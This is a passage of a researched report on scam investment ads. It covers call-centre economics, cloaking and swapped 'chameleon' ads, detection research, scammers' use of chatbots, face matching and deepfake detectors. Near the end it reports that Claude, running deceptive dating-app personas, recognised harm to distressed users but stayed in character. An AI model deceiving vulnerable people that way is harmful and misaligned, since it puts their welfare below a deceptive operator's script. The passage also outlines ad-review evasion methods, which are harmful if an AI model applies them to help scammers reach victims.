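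Paying $1,000 for someone who has just deposited €250 makes sense only if that person is likely to hand over much more later. Qurium writes that the call centre expected at least $14,000 from the average victim. The network's recorded takings suggest a lower figure, the $9,000 mentioned above, but that is still more than 30 times the first deposit. At these rates, the people behind the 321 British Quantum AI ads, which had as many as 1.2 million views, would have needed only 20 to 40 depositors to earn back what they spent. This estimate is rough because nobody knows which call centres bought those names or at what price.

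Affiliates were also one of the call centres' main expenses. The Sapphire Network paid them at least $11 million in 12 months, according to Qurium. Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* puts the network's spending on internet phone services at at least €1 million since late 2020. Both figures are minimums, but the network seems to have spent far more on finding people to call than on phone services.

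Most of the affiliates operated openly. Some had been in business for a decade, and 10 of the 13 sponsors of parties held alongside marketing conferences in 2022 were supplying the Sapphire Network with victims. A manager at GetLinked told Qurium that the company had no duty to know how customers used its software, and that responsibility should lie with the social media platforms that allow the ads. Google said it prohibits scam ads and suspends the advertisers, and Meta said it would act if it found violations.

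### What happens when an affiliate loses its ads

If Meta identifies one of these affiliates and closes all its ad accounts on the same day, the affiliate loses whatever it had spent on ads that hadn't yet produced a deposit. The call centre loses none of that money, because it pays only for depositors.

When an affiliate is banned, the call centre loses some future victims, but not many. Qurium found hundreds of affiliates in the leak, of whom 20 to 25 did most of the work, so without a typical member of that group the call centre would lose about one new victim in 20. The other affiliates can still see the same offer on GetLinked, and the banned one may soon return. Some affiliates operated under several company names, and Qurium could tell that they were the same business only because the payments ended up in the same crypto wallets, which Meta can't see.

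The call centre also keeps the contact details of everyone who has filled in a form. Thirteen out of 14 haven't paid anything yet, and an agent can ring them again. Those who have paid are worth even more, because most of the money comes after the first deposit.

The trading platform survives because the ads never named it. When a financial regulator finds a platform and publishes a warning, the call centre can switch to another. *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) tracks ten of the Sapphire Network's brands after such warnings. Deposits typically fell to almost nothing within months, and then a new brand took over. The warnings evidently worked against individual brands, but not against the network. Of the 81 brands, 49 claimed to be in Switzerland, three of them at the same address on Zurich's most expensive shopping street. One agent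 who told a client he worked in Geneva was on the payroll in Bulgaria.

The money moves separately from the ads, through firms that don't need ad accounts. Agents sent victims to online payment services such as Revolut and Wise, which Financial Mirror describes as less strictly regulated than ordinary banks, or to cryptocurrency. They also coached victims on what to tell their banks, such as that they were paying for theatre tickets. The money then passed through shell companies, sometimes with fake invoices to explain it. In one case reporters followed it from Spain and Britain through the United Arab Emirates and Hungary to Cyprus and North Macedonia, where they lost track of it. Some payment firms charged the call centres 10 to 17 per cent, according to Media Street, far more than a mainstream provider would.

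Removing ads is still worthwhile. The call centres spent so much on affiliates because they had no cheaper source of victims. Affiliates also use text messages, pop-ups and paid influencers, but Qurium found that social media ads were their most common method. If every affiliate lost its ads at once, the call centres would probably be in serious trouble within months. But closing the affiliates' accounts one at a time gives the rest a chance to fill the gap.

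### Same templates, perhaps different people

The evidence so far shows scammers reusing the same method. The fake news page, the form, the call and the small first deposit appear in both the 2021–2024 leak and the 2026 campaigns that Bitdefender documented. The deposits are also similar in size, at €250 for the Sapphire Network and 1,200 lei on the Romanian page. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* describes an earlier operation in which agents in Ukraine used foreign names and addresses and promised enormous returns.

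Showing that the same people are responsible is much harder. A.K. Group and the Sapphire Network used similar scripts and training materials, and even some of the same phone companies, payment firms and affiliates, yet reporters who spent six months studying their files concluded that the two were completely separate. Matching scripts may therefore mean only that two campaigns share a supplier.

Technical traces are better evidence. In Bitdefender's data, some Greek campaigns with different stories shared a tracking code and an access token, which points to one operator. A set of Romanian ads that resembled the others ran on different infrastructure, which suggests a different operator. The researchers estimated from such comparisons that two or three groups were behind the campaigns, with a smaller fourth set of ads.

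They also found Russian words in the names advertisers gave their campaigns, including marketing slang for setting bids by hand. Someone who worked in Russian evidently set up those campaigns, but this is weak evidence of where they lived or whom they worked for. Three campaigns contained Ukrainian text, and there was no evidence of any government's involvement. The researchers' best guess is a kind of franchise, in which regional operators share tools and a playbook. That fits the leak well, but it is still an inference, and no evidence here connects the advertisers of 2022 with those of 2026.

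Police could end a single gang's scam by arresting the gang, but a trade with many suppliers would carry on without the people arrested.

### Arrests since the leak

The industry has survived a ban before. Israel was its centre until 2017, when the country outlawed trading in binary options. Many of these firms had been selling these all-or-nothing bets on a price. After the ban, many scammers opened call centres in Ukraine, Bulgaria, Georgia and Albania and moved on to crypto.

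The leak had its clearest effect in Georgia. Reporters exposed A.K. Group on 5 March 2025, and eight days later prosecutors asked for a freeze on property belonging to its owner, its manager and several others, according to Civil.ge's *Prosecutor Freezes Scammers’ Assets Following Journalistic Investigation*. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* reports that prosecutors have since charged 11 people. But the business didn't stop at once. iFact's *The Return of the Scammers* found that A.K. Group paid its internet phone provider another $3,000 in late March, after prosecutors had requested the freeze.

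The call centres may have lasted so long partly because they paid for protection. OCCRP's *Protected Fraud* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Georgian court sentenced a man to 12 years for passing bribes from call centres to a relative who ran the country's security service at the time. Prosecutors say the security chief received $1.365 million in 2021 and 2022. The trial was closed to the public, and the convicted man's lawyer says there is no evidence of bribery.

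The larger operation has faced fewer publicly known consequences. Whole offices in Bulgaria seemed to empty after reporters made contact, but the leak doesn't identify the founders. In December 2025, nine months after the exposé, Farran and Lozovsky found 15 of the 81 platforms still online.

European police have meanwhile begun to go after the suppliers. *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* (Riehle, 2026) describes raids, arrests and seizures in at least seven countries in October and November 2025, aimed at a crypto fraud network that had laundered more than €700 million. The November searches included companies that had offered affiliate marketing. According to the official explanation in Albanian Daily News' *International Takedown of Cryptocurrency Fraud Network Laundering over EUR 700 Million*, the industry can't function without the personal details that deceptive ads collect.

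The ads continued after the November raids. Bitdefender collected its 310 campaigns less than three months later, and in April 2026 the California Attorney General's Office described deceptive ads and deepfakes on Meta's platforms as a growing problem (*Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams*, 2026). There might have been more ads without the arrests, but nobody has published a count of any one network's ads before and after a raid, so their effect on advertising is unknown.

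The most recent operation, in November 2026, again targeted a supplier. Police arrested seven people and shut down more than 100 servers, according to *International investment fraud scheme dismantled*, from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Investigators suspect a company in Cyprus and Israel of building fake trading platforms and selling victims' details to call centres in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia. Turgeman (2026), in *Three Israelis arrested in Europol's $4.5M investment fraud probe*, reports that police caught two of the suspects in Italy, where they had gone for a currency-trading conference. Two of the seven have since been released after questioning. The case began in 2022, when a German couple complained that they couldn't withdraw their savings.

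## Ads that show reviewers one thing and users another

The people behind the 2026 investment ads hid where their links led. The usual way to do this is cloaking, which works because a web server responds to each visitor separately, and whoever runs the server can choose which page each visitor sees.

### How a cloaked page works

When someone clicks a link, the website receives information about the visitor. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sort this information into four types: the name the browser reports, the network address it connects from, technical details of how it connects and displays pages, and its behaviour over time. Honest websites use this information to choose a language or keep out spam bots. A cloaked site uses it to guess which visitors are reviewers and shows them a harmless page or an error message.

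A platform that opens the link only once, before the ad runs, is easy to fool because its visit may come from one of its own addresses or from a data centre, where hardly anyone browses the web. When Duan, Wang and Lee studied the problem in *Cloaker Catcher* (2017), lists of these addresses were already easy to find online, and commercial tools kept them up to date.

Repeating the check doesn't help if the server recognises the platform's address, because every visit gets the same harmless page. If each visit instead had an independent, even chance of getting the scam page, five visits would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time.

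Cloaking can also turn away people the scammer wants to reach. Varonis' *1Campaign* (2026) describes a cloaking service built for Google ads, whose dashboard showed that one campaign had let through only 10 of 1,676 visitors. Varonis, which sells a product for detecting such pages, takes this as evidence that the service is good at keeping out security companies. But some of the 1,666 blocked visitors may have been ordinary people whom the filter misjudged, and the scammer had probably paid for the click of any who came through an ad. The more closely reviewers' visits resemble those of ordinary users, the more potential victims a scammer must turn away to stay hidden.

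Nobody knows how common cloaked ads are. Duan and colleagues checked about 25,000 pages linked from Google ads for popular searches and found that 17 were cloaked. But they didn't visit from Google's own IP addresses, so they would have missed any site that showed a different page only to those addresses.

Some scam ads send the visitor on to another site. In an example from *ScamWorld* (2026), the top sponsored result on Google for a television on wheels led to a page with the same television at the same price. After about a second, that page redirected the visitor to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. According to Google's own AI summary, ALDI didn't sell such a television. It is unclear whether the advertiser hid the redirect from Google's reviewers or the reviewers missed it.

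### Ads that change after approval

A scammer can also change the ad itself. Social Media Lab, a Toronto research group, described these "chameleon ads" in *The Hidden Game* a few days before Canada's election of 28 April 2025. The scammer gets a harmless ad approved, such as one for shoes, then swaps in a fake endorsement by a politician and a link to a crypto scam. After a short run, the scammer pauses the ad and restores the harmless version, so a reviewer who follows up on a victim's complaint sees only the shoe ad.

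One such ad that the Lab describes had six versions, four with pictures of running shoes and two with well-known Canadian politicians. The Ad Library listed it as active since 14 March, but it had run on and off for only 22 hours in total. It carried no political label, so Meta's own rules did not require the company to archive it. The Lab says its only lasting evidence of these ads is the screenshots it took by hand.

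One ad can't show how common the method is, and the Lab doesn't say how many others it found. The order of events is also partly the Lab's interpretation, since the six versions prove that the ad changed but not which versions Meta reviewed, or when. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says that when an advertiser edits a rejected ad, Meta treats it as new and reviews it again. If Meta does the same with approved ads, it probably reviewed the version showing the politicians and approved it. In that case, the version showing shoes would have helped the advertiser mainly afterwards, when someone complained.

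Meta should find the chameleon ad easier to catch than a cloaked page. A cloaked page is on the scammer's server, and the platform sees only what that server sends. All six versions of the ad were on Meta's own systems, and even outsiders could look at them. If an ad changes from shoes to a politician, software could hold it until a person has checked it.

### Meta's lawsuits of February 2026

On 26 February 2026 Meta sued advertisers in Vietnam, Brazil and China. Only the Vietnamese case concerns cloaking. Meta alleges that the cloaked ads offered big discounts on brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. Buyers gave their card details, never received the goods, and then found recurring charges.

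Law360's *Meta Platforms Inc. v. Lam* (2026) lists the Vietnamese case as a contract dispute. Meta is presumably relying on the terms that advertisers accept. Its advertising rules forbid advertisers to limit Meta's access to the page an ad leads to, "such as through cloaking".

The other suits concern fake endorsements. Meta accuses two people in Brazil of altering celebrities' images and voices to sell fraudulent health products. It accuses another Brazilian operation, Brites Corp, of using deepfakes of a prominent doctor to advertise health products that lacked regulatory approval, and of selling courses that taught its methods. The Chinese defendant, Shenzhen Yunzheng Technology, allegedly used celebrities to draw people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into fake investment groups. Konnath (2026), in *Meta Targets Chinese Co. For 'Celeb-Bait' Ad Fraud Scheme*, reports that Meta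 filed that suit in a California federal court as well.

If the allegation about the courses is true, a judgment against Brites Corp would do little to stop its students, and Meta doesn't say how many there were. Meta has also pursued others who sell help to scammers, sending cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners that had offered to restore banned accounts or rented out trusted ones.

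A Californian judgment may be hard to enforce in Vietnam or China. Meta probably hurt the defendants sooner by suspending their payment methods, disabling related accounts, blocking their websites and passing the details to other companies.

Meta also announced AI tools that analyse cloaking and detect ads that redirect people to harmful sites. It says the tools let it reject such ads and respond to users' reports faster. But Meta doesn't say in the announcement how many cloaked ads the tools catch, how many they miss or how many honest advertisers they reject by mistake.

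### The trade in evasion tools

Scammers don't need to know how to build cloaking tools because they can use existing services. The developer of 1Campaign has maintained it for more than three years, with support channels on the messaging app Telegram, according to Varonis. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cloaking Tools Enable Harder-to-Detect Cyber-Attacks* describes rival services that use machine learning to separate real users from automated scanners. One of them began as a tool for affiliates whose ads broke platform rules, and scammers now also use it to hide phishing sites, according to BetaNews' *Cloaking-as-a-service set to reshape the phishing landscape*. Not all customers are after money. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Doppelganger, a pro-Russian disinformation network, relied on cloaking from the same advertising technology industry that serves ordinary online hucksters.

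The best figures on how evasion code spreads come from phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake login pages. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 600 of them (46 per cent) blocked visitors from listed network addresses. The lists had more than five million entries, but only about 450,000 were distinct, so each distinct entry appeared about 11 times on average. In 126 kits, the evasion files were identical.

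More kits blocked Tri-County Communications Cooperative, a telecoms provider, than any other organisation. It appeared in some 440 kits, compared with 412 for Google, though the lists contained only two of its addresses. Hundreds of criminals probably didn't choose independently to block the same two addresses. Presumably someone once had a reason to add them, and everyone else copied the list.

Phishing kits are only an analogue of scam ads. They mostly steal passwords and card numbers, and many of the pages built with them never have to pass ad review. The sample may also leave out the best kits, because researchers can study only those that someone has found. The share of kits with any evasion is uncertain. Ousat and colleagues found no evasion in 284 kits, 22 per cent of their sample, whereas an earlier study cited in *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) found cloaking in 96.5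 per cent of 2,933 kits.

Copying kits saves scammers work but makes the copies easier to recognise. Ousat and colleagues found that 276 kits had exactly the same code structure as at least one other, even where the pages looked different. They also found that 498 kits used the same outside service to look up a visitor's location, so defenders can approach one company instead of hundreds of criminals. Ad platforms have less evidence because the filtering code stays on the scammer's server, but they can still look for shared hosting, redirects and page structure.

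### Making the reviewer look like a customer

The most direct way to counter cloaking is to visit the page as a plausible victim would. Nakano and colleagues tested this in March 2025 on 32,487 suspicious web addresses. Their system first looks up similar sites it has encountered before. A language model then infers the scammer's likely target, such as someone in Japan using an Android phone on a home connection, and the system visits again posing as that person.

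A conventional check from an American data centre caught 46 to 62 per cent of the phishing sites, depending on the detection software used. The adaptive visits caught 86.5 to 95 per cent. Choosing a user-like disguise at random caught only 50 to 68 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing the right disguise.

The language model cost between $0.002 and $0.027 per address and added roughly six seconds to each check. For a million landing pages, the model would cost $2,000 to $27,000, excluding the cost of the home and mobile connections from which the visits must come. That is small compared with what the largest scam campaigns have paid Meta for ads.

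False alarms may be the larger problem. The system flagged about 10 to 17 per cent of the pages that counted as harmless. Some of these may have been phishing pages, because the researchers used other security tools to decide which pages were harmless, and cloaking can fool those tools too. The addresses tested were also already suspicious, so ordinary ads would probably set off fewer false alarms. Even so, a platform with millions of honest advertisers could hardly ban people because the system flagged their ads, but it could use the flags to decide which ads a person should review.

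Comparing several visits has a similar problem, because honest pages change often. In a study of how websites treat AI agents, Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison flagged 7.2 per cent of sites by chance. They cut this to below 1 per cent by making extra visits to learn how much each page normally varies, and still found 97 per cent of the differences they had planted as a test. This required several visits to each page, spread over a minute or two. A comparison also works only if at least one visit gets the scam page.

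A site that turns away a bot isn't necessarily a scam. When Chen and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites using the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21 per cent refused to serve the page. Ad platforms have an advantage because they can require advertisers to give reviewers access. A site that turned away Meta's reviewer would break Meta's rules, whatever the reason.

Duan and colleagues instead checked for cloaking in the user's own browser, where a scam page must eventually appear to deceive anyone. Their browser extension compared the page the user saw with copies a server had collected while posing as a search engine. In a test on about 6,500 sites, which the researchers had labelled partly by hand, it caught 97.1 per cent of cloaked sites and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal ones. This method also avoids test clicks on ads, which may cost the advertiser more than $100 each.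 A platform could leave its own test clicks off the bill, but outside researchers can't. The drawback is privacy, because the version they tested sent the server the addresses of some of the pages people visited.

### Edits and reports

Platforms can counter swapped ads by reviewing every edit. Google's *About the ad review process* says that any change to an ad restarts the review, which usually takes up to one business day. An honest shop that corrects a price may therefore lose a day's sales. Google doesn't say how many scams these reviews catch. These reviews can't catch a scammer who changes the website but leaves the ad alone.

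Someone who reports a scam has usually seen the real page, even if the reviewer saw a harmless one. But if the reviewer opens the link a day later, the server may send the harmless version, or the scammer may have restored the original content. The platform would need to save what the user saw at the time, which means storing more data about what people view. Reports also come only after the scam has reached somebody.

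Even a reviewer who gets past the cloaking may find little to object to, since the page behind an investment ad may contain only a contact form. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) tried to follow scammers further by using software that posed as a victim in text conversations about fake jobs. The software tried to contact 7,028 numbers and got replies from 1,901. The researchers traced 354 cryptocurrency wallets that had received an estimated $12.3 million. A platform could use the same approach with the contact forms its ads lead to, but it would need staff as well as software. Pitumpe and Rahmati had to monitor the conversations continuously, and a person took over whenever the software's replies might have made a scammer suspicious.

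## AI-made endorsements and the attempts to detect them

Scammers can hide what is on the landing page, but they have to show the celebrity's face somewhere users can see it, usually in the ad. They used celebrities' images long before they could fake their speech. In 2018, the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis sued Facebook over scam ads that needed only his photograph and an invented quotation.

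Scammers used false endorsements before AI. AI can save them money and work, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these savings than for others.

### What AI saves the scammer

AI most obviously saves scammers effort on video. Faking a video of a prime minister recommending a trading platform used to take a skilled editor or an impersonator. Now an ordinary user can put someone's face into a video within minutes using a consumer website, according to *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026). Besides the altered footage of Keir Starmer and Karoline Leavitt, scammers used fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy in 2026 investment scams. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bank of Italy videos as a reason to want better detectors.

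It is much less clear how many more victims a fake video endorsement brings in than a photograph. To find out, someone would have to run the same ad with and without the video. Affiliates can easily do this because they routinely compare versions of an ad, but they don't publish the results.

The nearest evidence comes from companies whose chatbots scammers have used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares several scam and propaganda operations and concludes that AI-made content didn't determine how well they did. Some AI-written propaganda posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the account's popularity seemed to matter more. OpenAI thought ad targeting was a key reason people responded to the one romance scam that bought ads.

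Translation is the best-documented use. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the scam groups it banned that year mostly fitted AI into existing methods, using it to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One group, probably in Cambodia, filled WhatsApp groups with half a dozen fake investors who discussed their profits. The scammers wrote the whole conversation in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate it all at once. In the romance scam, ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and the Indonesian-speaking staff who dealt with victims.

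AI could also produce hundreds of versions of an ad, each different enough to get past software that looks for copies. Scammers may well do this, but the benefits advertisers described earlier had little need to, since some of their exact copies got through anyway. A more worrying example is an investment scam probably run from Nigeria. Its operators asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans with social media ads, how to hide their own location and how to avoid the platforms' restrictions. They then pointed the model to a platform's public terms of service and asked it to check their draft ads against them. An honest advertiser might reasonably ask for the same check. (Meta's own ad tools have even rewritten a scam ad in a test.)

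Scammers also use AI to forge documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that made images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. A separate group, posing as lawyers who could recover scam losses, generated a New York State Bar Association membership card. Anthropic (2025) included AI-powered "synthetic identity services" among its fraud case studies.

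The forged passports may have been meant to impress victims, as the bar card was. They could in principle help someone pass advertiser verification, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used them to open an ad account, and anyone who can buy an approved account for $18 has little reason to forge a passport for one.

### Automated conversation

The romance scam that bought ads, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait", used AI at almost every stage. ChatGPT wrote the text of its ads, which promoted a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The final and largest demand was known as the "kill".

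The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't check either figure. (It had less trouble establishing what some of its users did for a living. One asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".)

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger-scale automation by an app studio in China, which ran more than 20 dating apps presented as fully human. Users paid to keep conversations going. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, and were instructed never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.

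Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each person contacted. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, a small company would need about 350 employees working seven days a week to do the same work.

The studio still needed people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. A smaller AI model suggested three replies for them to choose from. People also took over from the chatbot before the large payments in Date Bait. The dating apps could automate more of the work because they made money from many small purchases, so nobody had to persuade a customer to transfer their savings.

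These cases show what is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and the dating apps weren't selling investments or government benefits. Counting news stories about AI scams wouldn't show how common they are either because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, incident databases built from the news contain too many dramatic events reported in English and too few slow, widespread ones.

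### What happens after an AI company bans a scammer

OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts behind all these operations. According to OpenAI, scammers "very often" respond to disruption by trying to start again after changing some of their behaviour, presumably to avoid detection. Some groups in Cambodia told ChatGPT to remove the long dashes that readers associated with AI writing. When WhatsApp banned the fake investors' groups, the operators wrote to their targets claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them.

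OpenAI doesn't say how many banned scammers get back in. After banning the Poipet network, it took steps to make a return harder, but it hasn't said what they were or whether they worked. Anthropic found that the dating app studio used large numbers of throwaway accounts, many of them obtained through resellers in China, so losing any one account would hardly have mattered.

The clearest published case of a banned user returning involves biology rather than fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

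The tools for returning are easy to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers using publicly available programs that register AI accounts and complete the text-message check automatically, or that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind one connection. Scammers could use them too. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* reports that scammers already register ordinary Google accounts in bulk to impersonate police forces. The advisory doesn't cover misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, so there is less public evidence about scammers using Gemini than about those using ChatGPT or Claude.

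An AI account is probably even easier to replace than an ad account. An ad account may have a payment history, an approval or a trusted agency behind it, whereas a scammer who wants a message translated can use almost any model. The dating app studio already used models from several providers for different jobs. Scammers can also run an open model on their own computers, where no company can ban them. In an unrelated surveillance case in Mali, Anthropic's ban stopped the developer from using Claude, but the finished system ran on a local model and kept working.

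AI companies also have trouble recognising the work as fraud. The instructions for the dating personas read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

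The bans may still be useful for what the companies learn from them. Scammers paste their victims' replies, staff reports and accounts into chatbots, so an AI company can see parts of the business that an advertising platform can't. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp and later shared information with the industry and the authorities. If that information leads them to the network's ad accounts, websites and payment routes, it could disrupt the scams far more than taking away a chatbot used for translation.

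OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company has an interest in reporting a high ratio, and it can count only the scammers it recognises.

### Matching faces

Platforms have tried two technical defences against AI-made endorsements. The first, face matching, compares the face in a suspect ad with known photographs of a public figure. Meta announced a trial of it in October 2024, three years after shutting down Facebook's general face recognition system over privacy concerns.

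When Meta's ordinary systems suspect that an ad is a scam and that it shows a public figure at risk of impersonation, software compares the face in the ad with the person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If they match and Meta decides that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. Meta says it deletes the facial data from the ad straight away, whether or not there was a match.

After a test with a small group of celebrities, Meta began enrolling about 50,000 public figures, who could opt out. In March 2025 it added Britain and the EU, where public figures have to opt in. Meta later said that about half a million public figures were covered worldwide.

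Meta has published little about the results of face matching. It reported that users' complaints about "celeb-bait" ads fell by about a fifth in the first half of 2025, but complaints about scam ads of all kinds were falling too. Andy Stone cited a 58 per cent drop over 18 months, which is about a quarter every six months if the decline was steady. At that rate, complaints about scam ads in general fell slightly faster than complaints about celeb-bait, so the drop in celeb-bait complaints is not evidence that face matching helped. A proper test would compare enrolled public figures with similar people who weren't enrolled, and count the scam ads users saw rather than the complaints they made.

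Face matching works equally well on a deepfake, a stolen clip or a photograph, because it doesn't depend on how the scammer made the image. A better video generator doesn't help the scammer evade it either, since the victim still has to recognise the face.

But it protects only the people on the list. The doctor whose likeness Brites Corp allegedly used may be famous among Brazilian patients but unknown to Meta. The elderly people recommending "senior cards" in 2026 were probably AI-generated, so there were no real photographs to compare them with. Some ads on Adam Klotz's page imitated only a president's voice. A scammer can also run an ad without a face and show the celebrity only on a cloaked landing page.

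A match also doesn't prove fraud. Newspapers advertise articles about politicians, candidates appear in their own ads and in their opponents', and some celebrity endorsements are real. Meta still has to decide whether the ad is a scam, and it compares faces only if its other systems have already flagged the ad as a possible scam. If those systems classify it as an ordinary shoe ad, the face matcher may never run.

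In September 2025 Singapore's police ordered Meta to strengthen its measures against scam ads, accounts and pages that impersonated senior government office holders, including by using better face recognition. Meta also had to give priority to reports from users in Singapore. The order was the first of its kind under the country's Online Criminal Harms Act. Meta had until the end of the month to comply or face a fine of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000), with further daily fines if it still didn't comply. Two months later Singapore ordered Apple and Google to stop scammers from posing as government agencies in their messaging services.

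Meta's revenue from the four scam campaigns, $67 million a month, would have covered the maximum initial fine in about eight hours. The order may have worked for reasons other than the fine, since few companies want to defy a government in public. But because it protects office holders, scammers can use a banker or a television presenter instead. Judging the order would require knowing how many scam ads of all kinds people in Singapore saw before and after it, not just how many showed ministers.

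### Detecting synthetic media

The second defence is deepfake detection, which is meant to identify synthetic pictures, recordings and videos. A detector gives each item a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real material.

Detectors often do well in laboratory tests and then fail on material from the internet. Pagon and colleagues investigated what the tests measure. They took general-purpose AI models not trained to spot fakes and added a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the model's internal measurements. If this combination scored nearly as well as a specialised detector, a good score would not be strong evidence that the detector had learned much about forgery.

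On a collection of videos from 31 AI generators, the simple classifier scored 88.5 and the best specialised detector scored 89.8. These scores are AUC, the percentage chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100. On a collection of faked celebrity faces, the simple classifier scored 79.7 and the best specialised detector scored 83.

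The averages also hide large differences between generators. The simple classifier's score on video ranged from 63, not far above guessing, to 100. It recognised an average of 89 per cent of cloned voices across 84 generators, but only 39 per cent of those from the hardest one. A scammer whose ads keep getting caught may therefore be able to evade the detector by trying another video or voice tool, without understanding how the detector works.

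Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 tools in July 2026 on 100 images they chose for difficulty, such as face swaps, stills from AI video, compressed frames and real photographs partly edited with AI. Commercial detectors typically did best, followed by general AI models that can process images, then free detectors. However, the best free detectors were competitive with the leading general models.

The researchers' main warning is that accuracy figures can mislead. Of the 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would be 79 per cent accurate but useless. The researchers therefore ranked the tools by a measure that gives such a program zero. They also found that some tools ranked images well from real to fake but had a badly chosen threshold for calling an image fake, so these tools classified images poorly when used as sold.

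Neither study used a representative sample of ads. The July test also included only 21 real images, too few to measure low false-alarm rates. One mistake would produce a rate of nearly 5 per cent, and for an advertising platform the difference between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent matters a great deal.

### Why half the alarms can be false

For example, suppose 1 ad in 100 is a scam, and a detector catches 95 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ads. Most people would call such a detector excellent.

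Out of 10,000 ads, 100 are scams, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are honest, and it flags 99 of those. So it raises 194 alarms, of which 95 are right:

95 ÷ (95 + 99) ≈ 49 per cent

A platform that banned every advertiser the detector flagged would ban slightly more honest ones than scammers. The detector hasn't malfunctioned. Honest ads are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers nearly all the scams. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common scams are among the ads checked:

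| Scams among 10,000 ads (invented) | Scams flagged | Honest ads flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |

Catching more scams barely increases the share of a detector's flags that are correct. In the middle row, a detector that caught all 100 scams would still be right in only half of its flags. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about 91 per cent.

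The platform can also raise the base rate by checking more suspicious ads, such as those from new accounts that show a politician and link to a week-old website. This is a good reason for Meta to use face matching only on ads it already suspects. If it sends flagged ads to a human reviewer, as it could with suspected cloaking, the reviewer would look at 194 ads instead of 10,000 in the middle row's scenario and still see 95 of the 100 scams.

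### Synthetic doesn't mean fraudulent

The invented example also made the favorable assumption that the detector could identify scams. Real deepfake detectors identify synthetic media, which many honest advertisers also use. A small shop may generate the background of a product photograph or the voice in a video, often with tools the platform supplies.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that all 100 scams and a tenth of the 9,900 honest ads use synthetic media. Even a perfect deepfake detector would flag 1,090 ads, of which only 9 per cent would be scams. That share will fall further as more honest advertisers use AI.

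Scams don't need synthetic media, and many of the 2026 investment ads may have had none. A scammer can take real footage of a banker leaving an interview and lie in the caption about why the banker left, and a detector that classifies the footage as genuine will be correct.

Labels that record where media came from have the same limitation. Some cameras and AI tools attach a signed record to each file under a standard called C2PA. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) notes that saving the file in another format or recording the screen can remove this record, and that even an intact record shows the file's origin rather than the intent behind it.

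Ho and colleagues argue that even perfect detection of fake video and voice calls wouldn't necessarily prevent deception, because the warning may come too late or the victim may ignore it. They propose judging a defence by how many attacks it stops before the victim complies and how many honest conversations it leaves alone. They also want developers to state the base rate behind any claim about how often their alarms are right.

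Ads are easier to check than live calls in one respect, because a platform can hold an ad before anyone sees it. The same test would work well for ads. The platform needs to know whether the person agreed to the endorsement and whether the offer is real, and sometimes it could ask the person. A public figure enrolled in face matching could approve a list of advertisers, and Meta could hold suspect ads from everyone else. This would take some work from celebrities' agents, and it wouldn't suit news or political criticism, which shouldn't need the subject's permission.

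### The Ronaldo Nazário video

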